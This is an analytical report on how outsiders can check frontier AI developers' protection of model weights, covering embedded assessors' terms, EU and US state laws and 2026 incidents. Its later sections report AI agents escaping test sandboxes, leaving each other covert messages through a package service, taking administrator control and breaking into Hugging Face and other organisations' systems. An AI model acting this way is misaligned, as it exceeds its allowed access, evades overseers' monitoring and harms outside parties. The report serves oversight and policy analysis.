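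ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes Transluce's job as finding gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models. Goodfire will use tools that examine a model's inner workings to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. This work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but helping to debug training runs is different from checking OpenAI's claims about them.

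Researchers quickly complained that none of this amounted to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

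OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is reasonable for a first phase, but an engineer worried about a safeguard may not want to raise it with OpenAI listening.

In September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing requires the same access an employee has, because tests of a finished model couldn't have caught failures like the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Under the agreement, Apollo will see training data and intermediate versions of models, which addresses much of that concern. But it accepted less access to people and documents than its own standard requires.

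Mowshowitz concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge but plausibly meets the White House Accord. OpenAI mentioned the accord but not the pledge in its announcement. If he is right, Desai's worry was justified, because Anthropic and OpenAI can both claim to be keeping the same promise while giving their assessors very different access.

### The engagements compared

| Assessor and developer | Subject | Access | Duration | Payment | Publication |
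| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, with three exceptions | Unclear | METR takes none | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow | One review so far agreed | Unclear | Needs Anthropic's approval |
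| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, model behaviour | More limited than METR's | Unclear | Unclear | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly subvert their developers | Selected models, data and monitoring; approved staff | Four months | Unclear | Two reports; no redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run; possibly monitoring | Samples of model versions and records | Unclear | METR takes none | Unclear |
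| Goodfire at OpenAI | Debugging and alignment during training | "Deep access", not defined further | Unclear | Unclear | Some findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The payment entries for METR come from its general policy. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for this work, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens to use their models for free. It has substantial other funding, and reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

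An assessor that takes no fee still depends on the company for future access. OpenAI could redact the outside report on the Hugging Face incident, and a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that OpenAI could also punish criticism by refusing future access or cutting off free tokens. The reader's conclusion that nobody should call the report independent "in any sense" goes too far, since the report included findings that embarrassed OpenAI. But assessors do have an incentive to avoid criticizing the company, and outsiders can't see what they leave out.

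### Whether OpenAI can suppress a bad finding

Reports of the November agreements seem to differ on what OpenAI can withhold. Mother Jones emphasises that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Apollo says that OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

The two statements are compatible because they apply at different stages. OpenAI can limit what Apollo sees during the assessment, but it can't ask Apollo afterward to remove a conclusion merely because it makes the company look bad.

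However, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect the conclusion and readers' ability to judge it. So a published report could contain a damaging finding whose supporting evidence outsiders can't examine.

Apollo also can't publish something it learns from staff unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer mentions over lunch that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a weekend, for example, Apollo might look for proof in the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the fact, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it means Apollo needs good access to records, and OpenAI decides how much access it gets.

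OpenAI has no right to suppress a finding by Apollo just because it is unfavourable, though it has other ways to weaken such a finding. It may have that right over findings by Goodfire, METR or Transluce, because it agreed different terms with each assessor.

Terms have also varied a lot over the past year, even for one assessor. In METR's pilot study of four companies in early 2026, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. That June, METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. OpenAI could redact their public summary, and they were not free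 to disclose the redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

The freedom to disclose redactions matters because readers can adjust how far they trust a summary if they know that the company removed something and the assessor can say whether it was important. If the assessor has to keep quiet, readers can't tell a complete summary from one that is missing its most damaging paragraph. Anthropic's terms for METR and OpenAI's terms for Apollo are better than the October terms in this respect.

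The companies didn't give up this control easily. Reuters reported in October, in the story NDTV carried, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open during them. The fear is partly reasonable, because details that reveal a model's risks can also help a competitor.

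### Whether anyone is checking the weights

None of the seven engagements has weight security as its stated subject. OpenAI says its initial assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use, and SecureBio is examining biological and chemical risk.

Two of the descriptions could be read to include security. Faculty's work will cover "other areas", which could include it. METR can publish on Anthropic's "practices", and how a company controls access to its weights is a practice. The three kinds of information that Anthropic keeps from METR don't obviously include access logs, so METR's team could perhaps ask for them. But the team has roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, who may be unable to see those logs themselves.

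By 5 November, METR had reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and the other on AI systems that automate research. SecureBio is working on a third, on biological and chemical weapons. No outside assessor has taken on the section on weight security, which Anthropic revised for the same edition.

The closest overlap is in work on AI agents as insiders. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (agents running without permission), but couldn't make them highly robust. In March, METR reported finding several new vulnerabilities in some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its agents. Apollo might come across evidence that a model had tried to copy its own weights, since that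 would count as subversion.

These studies can reveal weaknesses that a human thief could also use. They don't test two-party authorization or limits on outgoing data.

Government testers have done work closer to ordinary security testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI initially gave CAISI early access to help it understand the system. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let someone control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. This was a serious test with a published result, but it covered the security of a product and its users' accounts, so it doesn't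 show how well OpenAI protects the model file.

Testers don't always get to check repairs. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards after OpenAI said it had addressed a problem. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. An embedded assessor could also be unable to check a repair if their agreement with the company ends before the repair is finished.

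Companies have good reason to be careful about letting outsiders study how they secure model weights. In August 2026 METR disclosed two incidents in which attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. An assessor that held a detailed description of a developer's defences would be a more attractive target.

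But checking access controls doesn't require seeing everything companies are reluctant to share. An assessor can test a two-party rule from the company's records, without seeing the weights, architecture or training methods, and could do so on a company device that never leaves the building. The trade secrets that make alignment assessments hard to negotiate would matter less here, although the company would still have to protect the details of its systems.

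### Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia

The other four companies that signed the accord made the same promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

Google and Meta had already given METR some internal access. Along with Anthropic and OpenAI, they took part in its early-2026 pilot, which let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence about the risks of AI agents. METR said the pilot gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than previous engagements, and it tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026. Google and Meta have therefore been willing to show an assessor more than they show the public, but the pilot was about agents and didn't establish whether someone could steal the models' weights.

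SpaceXAI has provided METR with access and tokens for its research. CGTN (2026) reported in May that SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had also agreed to let the US government evaluate new models before release. Pre-release testing can show a model's capabilities, but the testers don't need to see where the company keeps the weights or who can copy them.

Nvidia promised to bring in an outside assessor when it signed the accord, but its signature doesn't show that one has started work. Any of these four companies may already have an assessor examining its security under a confidential agreement.

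## What the law requires developers to show

A company that ignores the White House Accord breaks no law. But the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois each require large developers to protect their models or explain how they do it, and all four carry fines. The state laws make companies publish a description of their security, while the EU's lets a regulator question them in private. Only the Illinois law requires an independent audit, starting in 2028.

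### Europe's duty of "adequate" protection

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These are models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to a Commission announcement reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). Article 55 of the Act, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 55*, requires these providers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

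The article doesn't mention weights, but Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists model theft among the threats and securing the weights among the possible defences. The Act doesn't define "adequate", name a class of attacker or require an outside check of a company's security. For testing models against attack, Recital 114 allows "internal or independent external testing", so a company's own staff can do it.

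These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*), but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

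Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, came out in May 2025, so it probably has until then too.

### The Code of Practice and who signed it

Article 55 lets providers use a code of practice to show that they comply. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter is much more specific than the Act.

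A company that signs the chapter has to set a security goal, which names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. It then adopts the security measures in an appendix, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. The measures include:

- a register of every device and location that stores the weights
- controls that stop people copying weights to unmanaged devices, with alerts if someone tries
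- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit
- explicit authorisation for each person and program that can reach the weights, with regular audits of those permissions
- hardened software interfaces, for instance with limits on the rate of output
- background checks on staff, and safeguards against a model copying itself out
- outside security reviews, simulated attacks and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities.

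The register is a particularly good idea, because a company can't protect a research copy it has forgotten. Several controls in OpenAI's May 2026 framework closely match this list, including encryption, staff screening and limits on interfaces to the weights.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code. SpaceXAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Four of the five major developers have therefore accepted the same list of measures for protecting model weights, the broadest common commitment in any of these documents. Meta must still meet Article 55, but has to show in some other way that its protection is adequate.

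Signing is a promise and doesn't show that a company has put safeguards in place. Signatories describe their security to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and the public sees summaries at most. Because companies may substitute their own alternatives, a reader can't assume that a particular signatory keeps the register or limits its interfaces.

### The Commission's first questions

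The Commission used its new powers within a month. More than 30 companies had received information requests by 26 August 2026, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, dates the first requests to 29 August, but they must have gone out slightly earlier.

The Commission seems to have sent two sets of requests, one to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, and another to some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays a report by Euractiv, the Commission asked for evidence of measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how developers protect their physical infrastructure, what access they give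 outside evaluators, and whether they act on those evaluators' safety recommendations.

These questions address weight theft more directly than any that the embedded assessors have publicly agreed to ask. The Commission didn't at first name the companies it had written to. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* later reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had to give details of incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The Swiss financial site cash.ch reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, warned that highly capable models could fall into terrorists' hands.

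It isn't clear whether the companies are legally required to answer. Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding and says that a provider that ignores one, or gives a misleading answer, can face the full €15 million or 3% fine. Hardwareluxx says that the Commission can send either a simple request or a formal decision, and that nobody has said publicly which one OpenAI and Anthropic received. As of October, the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

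The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some experts think this exemption covers those incidents. But a Commission official argued that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the weights of a model still in training might also fall outside the Act, even though they would be just as useful to a thief.

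The answers may be the best information about weight security that anyone outside the companies has. But the Commission hasn't published them, and it will need capable people to judge them. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, which covers much more than weight theft.

A written answer has the same limits as any other company document, so the office would have to ask for the logs to learn whether staff followed a policy. Mondaq describes a power to interview people and inspect premises, but only for certain AI systems, and doesn't list it among the powers covering the models themselves.

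### California and New York require a description

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and that together with their affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

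Such a company has to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. This requirement covers tampering, which RAND left out of its security levels, and threats from staff, many of whom Anthropic left out of its ASL-3 standard.

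However, the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the bill, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer could probably comply by stating that it guards against outside criminals but makes no promises about engineers with access to the weights. The law does make the promises in a developer's framework legally binding, because failing to follow the framework is a violation.

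Each time a large developer launches a new model, it must also publish a summary of the steps it took for that model under the framework. In principle, readers could use these summaries to check whether the weight protections cover each release.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. The committee lists removing that requirement and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Anthropic supported the bill.

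New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's ten subjects almost word for word, including the one on weights. But it requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the company "handles" those subjects, which could give New York's regulators better grounds for rejecting a paragraph with no substance. The bill sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the law, but it doesn't require an audit. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50.

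### Which weights count as unreleased

All three state laws protect "unreleased" weights but don't define the word. As in OpenAI's framework, it could cover the weights of every private model or only those of models that haven't launched yet.

The laws partly support the narrower reading, because they require a developer to publish a model's "release date" when it makes the model available to customers. A company could therefore argue that a model's weights stop being unreleased on launch day, even though they remain secret. That would exclude the models customers are using now, whose weights are stored on the most machines.

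This reading fits the laws' purpose badly, because the risk of theft continues after a model launches. A court would probably prefer the broader reading. A company could avoid the ambiguity by writing "all weights that we have not published".

### A silent theft need not be reported

The state laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the authorities, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

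If a foreign intelligence service copies a developer's best model and quietly uses it for research, the developer may have no duty under these laws to tell any of the three states, because nobody has been hurt. It would have to report if the stolen model later contributed to a disaster, when the warning would be much less useful. According to the California committee, lawmakers had narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, as another concession to the bill's opponents.

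The EU's Code has broader reporting terms. Its signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including the loss of weights, to the AI Office within days.

California is due to publish a yearly summary of the incidents reported to it, without naming companies, from January 2027. A summary that lists no thefts of model weights would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

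### Illinois will require an audit

Illinois passed its AI safety law, SB 315, in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the third such state law and the first to require a yearly independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from relying on developers' written statements to verifying them.

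Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit covers weight security indirectly. The auditor checks compliance with all of Section 10, which requires a large developer to publish, implement and comply with a framework. That framework must cover the same practices for securing unreleased weights as in California, so an audit that skipped them would be incomplete.

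How much the auditor tests will depend on what the developer has written in its framework. If the developer promises that two people must approve every access to the weights, the auditor has to check whether they did, most likely by sampling the access records. If the developer promises "industry-standard protections", the auditor might accept a recent SOC 2 report. The auditor could conclude in both cases that the developer "substantially complied" with the law.

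The public report should help readers tell these cases apart. It must describe the auditor's methods and the kinds of information reviewed, list any material departures from the law's requirements, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, which should include access logs if the framework contains commitments about access. Those materials could support the kind of sampling that Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-2.

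The independence rules are decent. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the text doesn't clearly prevent the audit firm from also selling consulting to the developer. The auditor must also have experience of working with experts in "the safety of frontier models". The law doesn't separately require security expertise, so a team of excellent model testers could qualify even if none of them had audited an access-control system.

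Redactions may be a bigger problem, because a developer can remove information from the published report to protect its cybersecurity, and the findings on weight security are the most likely to qualify for removal. The developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive a redacted copy, so even they may not see the full findings.

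The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and the audit become compulsory only in January 2028. Developers must publish an audit report within 30 days of receiving it. No company has yet had to undergo an audit under this law, and the first reports will probably appear in 2028 or later. Developers violate the law if they skip the audit or fail to follow the framework. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the maximum penalties are the same as in New York, $1 million and then $3 million.

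### Bills in California and Congress

Two other California bills deal with the people who would check developers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI systems. Certification would have been voluntary, with some protection in lawsuits as the incentive. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence and conduct. This could have made audits more trustworthy, but no developer would have been required to have one. Neither bill became law that year.

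A proposal in Congress also covers independent security audits. It doesn't bind anyone, so it isn't evidence about current safeguards, but a federal law could affect the audit in Illinois.

The Illinois law lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal law, if the state's emergency management agency designates one. The federal law must require independent audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting", which doesn't mention the security of model weights. A developer could follow a federal law whose audits never examine its access controls and still count as complying with the Illinois law. The agency could prevent this by refusing to designate a federal law with that gap, because it must also be satisfied that the law addresses catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way.

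### The duties compared

| | Weights named | Duty to publish | Duty to answer a regulator | Duty to be audited | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026) | Only in the preamble | Nothing on security | Documents and access to models on request; serious incidents | None | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
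| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes | Summaries at most | Security measures and breaches described to the AI Office | Outside reviews on the list of measures | None of its own |
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Yes, if unreleased | Framework, and a report for each new model | Harmful incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, if unreleased | As in California, but "in detail" | As in California, with a shorter deadline for incidents | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
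| Illinois, SB 315 (framework and audit from January 2028) | Yes, if unreleased | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in New York | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Whether fines make published claims credible

Most of these duties produce more company statements, which outsiders still have to decide whether to believe. One argument for believing them is that large developers now risk a fine if they invent a safeguard. SB 53 bans any "materially false or misleading statement" by a large developer about how it implements or complies with its framework, and New York and Illinois have copied the ban.

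The strength of that reason depends on the size of the fine and the chance of getting caught. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance that California would discover a false claim and win the maximum penalty, the expected fine is $100,000, which is very little compared with the cost of building strong controls across every system that holds the weights. Misleading the European Commission is riskier. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, so the same 10% chance gives an expected fine of €60 million. On this crude arithmetic, developers have much more reason to be accurate in their private answers to the Commission than in their public statements to Californians.

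The calculation leaves out some consequences of being caught. One misleading document might contain several violations, and a company that lied about security could lose customers worth far more to it than the fine. Only the Attorney General can bring a case under SB 53, but California's suit against OpenAI, discussed in the next section, shows that the state is willing to sue a developer.

Developers also face a non-negligible chance of getting caught. SB 53 protects employees who manage these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and large developers have to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An engineer who knows that nobody has switched on the second approval can report it with some legal protection. Lawmakers removed contractors from these protections.

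Even perfect enforcement would mostly catch dishonest statements, because the ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a company says that every copy of its model weights is behind two-party authorization, and its security chief reasonably believes this, the statement is probably legal even if a research team has a copy that isn't protected. The threat of a fine gives readers some reason to think the company believes its claim, but much less reason to think the control worked all year.

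Another objection is that companies can write claims that are almost impossible to prove false. Unless a "motivated non-state actor" steals SpaceXAI's weights, a prosecutor would have to argue with experts about whether the company's security was sufficient to stop one. If an investigator found a copy of OpenAI's weights that one person could open alone, OpenAI could answer that it had listed multi-party approval only as an example. By contrast, a single log entry could disprove a claim that no employee has opened private weights this year without a colleague's approval.

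The law may encourage vague frameworks, because a company can be fined for breaking any precise promise it makes in one. The ban on "misleading" statements limits this a little, since vague statements can mislead. New York's requirement for detail may limit it more.

Still, California's ban was in force when OpenAI said in May 2026 that its controls were already in place, so it is fairly likely that OpenAI does use multi-party approval for at least some of its weights.

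The Illinois audit might make developers' security claims more credible than a larger fine would. False claims are now usually discovered only if an employee speaks up or something goes wrong. From 2028, a developer that makes a specific promise about its model weights can expect an outsider to check every year whether it is keeping that promise.

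## What security failures and investigations reveal

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, outsiders will learn whether a developer's safeguards work mostly from failures. In 2026, safeguards at four of the five major developers failed to keep AI agents inside test environments. Nobody is known to have stolen model weights in those incidents.

### What a failure proves, and what silence proves

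A single failure disproves the claim that a control always works on the affected system. The control might still usually work, because such failures could be rare. One failure is also weak evidence about the company's other systems, and even weaker evidence about its competitors.

How much reassurance a lack of reported thefts offers depends on how often thefts come to light. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has stolen a certain developer's weights. If only one theft in ten becomes public, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to

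(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%.

If nine in ten thefts become public, the estimate falls to about 2%. For theft by a state, 18% is probably more accurate, because RAND's experts said such attacks rarely become public.

Incident counts are a bad way to rank companies, because a developer that improves its monitoring will probably find more incidents, at least at first.

### Nobody has confirmed a theft of a current closed model

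There is no publicly confirmed theft of the weights of a current closed frontier model. The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted involved models that are now old. Later leaks of other material are easy to mistake for weight thefts.

In March 2026 Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents because its content management system made uploaded files public by default, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The files included draft announcements of an unreleased model. Anyone who found them could read Anthropic's assessment of the model but couldn't run it. The mistake was in a publishing system, so it provides little evidence about the systems that hold the model's weights.

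*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) cites security researchers who said they had found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications. They said other flaws would have let them see the company's code and ChatGPT users' chat logs, and that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. This is more worrying for the security of model weights than the Anthropic leak, since messages and code can contain passwords or reveal where a company stores its models. But a thief who can read an engineer's messages would still need to take further steps to copy a model.

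In September, US agencies described distillation campaigns targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which come from four of the five major developers. Distillation is not the theft of model weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the agencies blamed six China-based companies.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

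The best-documented failure of 2026 is the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July and published a longer account a month later in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. Agents running on these models worked through hacking exercises in isolated environments, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. They had no direct internet access, but they could use an internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. The agents found ways to leave each other messages through this service and to get online. Many were stuck on exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers and broke in to look for them.

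OpenAI gives a timeline that shows several earlier chances to stop this:

- By 26 May, agents in training runs had got online through the service. Around then an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and cases of internet access that OpenAI hadn't allowed.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test, and the on-call responders advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
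- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. They took it offline and fixed the weakness they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July agents got online again by another route. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.
- Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and by the next day it had linked the attack to its own agents.

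OpenAI told the public only a day after it made the connection, but it had taken about eight weeks to understand what its staff had begun to see in May. The company says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warnings, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

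On 27 June the monitoring tool raised an alert as intended, but the people reading the alert misjudged it. An auditor who checked only whether suspicious activity triggers alerts would have passed this control.

Some OpenAI employees had worried about monitoring well before July. Frenkel and colleagues saw emails in which two of them warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The employees say the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

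In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI said it restricts outgoing connections by default where models run. If that includes test environments, the agents got around an existing restriction. In that case, OpenAI had completed the implementation step of the six steps from a published safeguard to a broad one, but the control didn't operate effectively on this system.

The May and June compromises also fell within OpenAI's latest SOC 2 audit period, which ended on 30 June. But OpenAI's list of what the audit covers doesn't include this research environment, so the auditors may never have looked at it, and even an accurate report might have given no warning.

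### Other escapes in 2026

OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which models went outside their limits during tests run by other organisations, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, yapay zeka modellerinin sınırların dışına çıktığını açıkladı*. In a UK AI Security Institute test, a model that was allowed internet access interacted with real online services outside its task. In a test run by the security company Irregular, a configuration mistake gave a model internet access, and it broke into a real website that had the same name as its simulated target.

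OpenAI has been slower to disclose other cases. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports a Reuters finding that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to announce it. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company acknowledged an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems only after outsiders reported it.

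Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had got into three organisations' systems during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). According to Frenkel and colleagues, Google and Meta have also revealed that advanced models escaped tests and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge.

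| Developer and case | When it happened | Who noticed | Time until the developer disclosed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face noticed the attack; OpenAI traced it to its agents | 8 days after the attack ended |
| OpenAI, two outside tests | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Spring | OpenAI knew; Reuters made it public in September | Months, and only after the press report |
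| OpenAI, RubyGems | Unclear | Outsiders reported it first | Unclear |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Unclear | Up to nearly four months |
| Google and Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI has the most known incidents, according to Frenkel and colleagues. Its containment may have been worse, but it may also have run more tests of this kind, or more people may have looked for incidents there since July. SpaceXAI isn't among the companies Frenkel and colleagues name, which could reflect good containment, little testing or poor monitoring.

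### How far the escapes bear on weight theft

All of these were containment failures. According to the available accounts, the agents were mostly trying to complete their tasks, and none set out to copy a model. But on 19 July some of them gained administrator control of a research cluster and obtained credentials for the cloud services that manage OpenAI's secrets and identities. OpenAI doesn't mention model weights in its account of what they reached that day.

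The escapes are still relevant to the theft of weights, because a stolen file also needs a route out, and the agents found routes that OpenAI thought it had closed. The agents were back online on 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came 11 days later. In that time, an undetected thief could have sent out a one-terabyte file even at the lowest of the illustrative limits discussed earlier.

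That comparison is probably too pessimistic. A sensible company watches its weight storage more closely than a test environment, and a terabyte of data is easier to notice than short messages. One private file the agents downloaded during the attack was 731 megabytes, less than a thousandth of a terabyte.

People could also exploit weak internal controls. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* raises the possibility that a malicious employee could use a well-behaved internal model to send that model's weights to a foreign government. No such theft is known to have happened, but a model that can break into a cluster would be useful to someone attempting one.

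The clean-up provides the most direct evidence about weights. By 23 July OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work on the research model's family and locked down its weights. They later found another version of the model still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI also moved the family's weights into restricted storage, removed available copies from their original research locations and began replacing the encryption keys. These steps were sensible, but even in an emergency, with the whole company mobilised, OpenAI took about six more days to find every version in use. The register of weight locations in the EU's Code of Practice is meant to prevent this problem.

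### What the companies say they changed

OpenAI says it has rebuilt much of its research environment. Risky workloads run inside virtual machines, and two separate layers of network controls limit where they can connect. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI says it believes frontier training should now take place without live internet access. It also has its strongest models continually try to break out.

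One of the changes might help stop a human thief. OpenAI says approved network connections now have "volumetric detection", which presumably raises an alarm when unusually large amounts of data move. This is closer to Anthropic's egress limits than the controls OpenAI listed in May were, although an alarm doesn't slow the transfer. In August, OpenAI also promised to tighten access to model weights, citing both the incident and what its upcoming model Astra could do.

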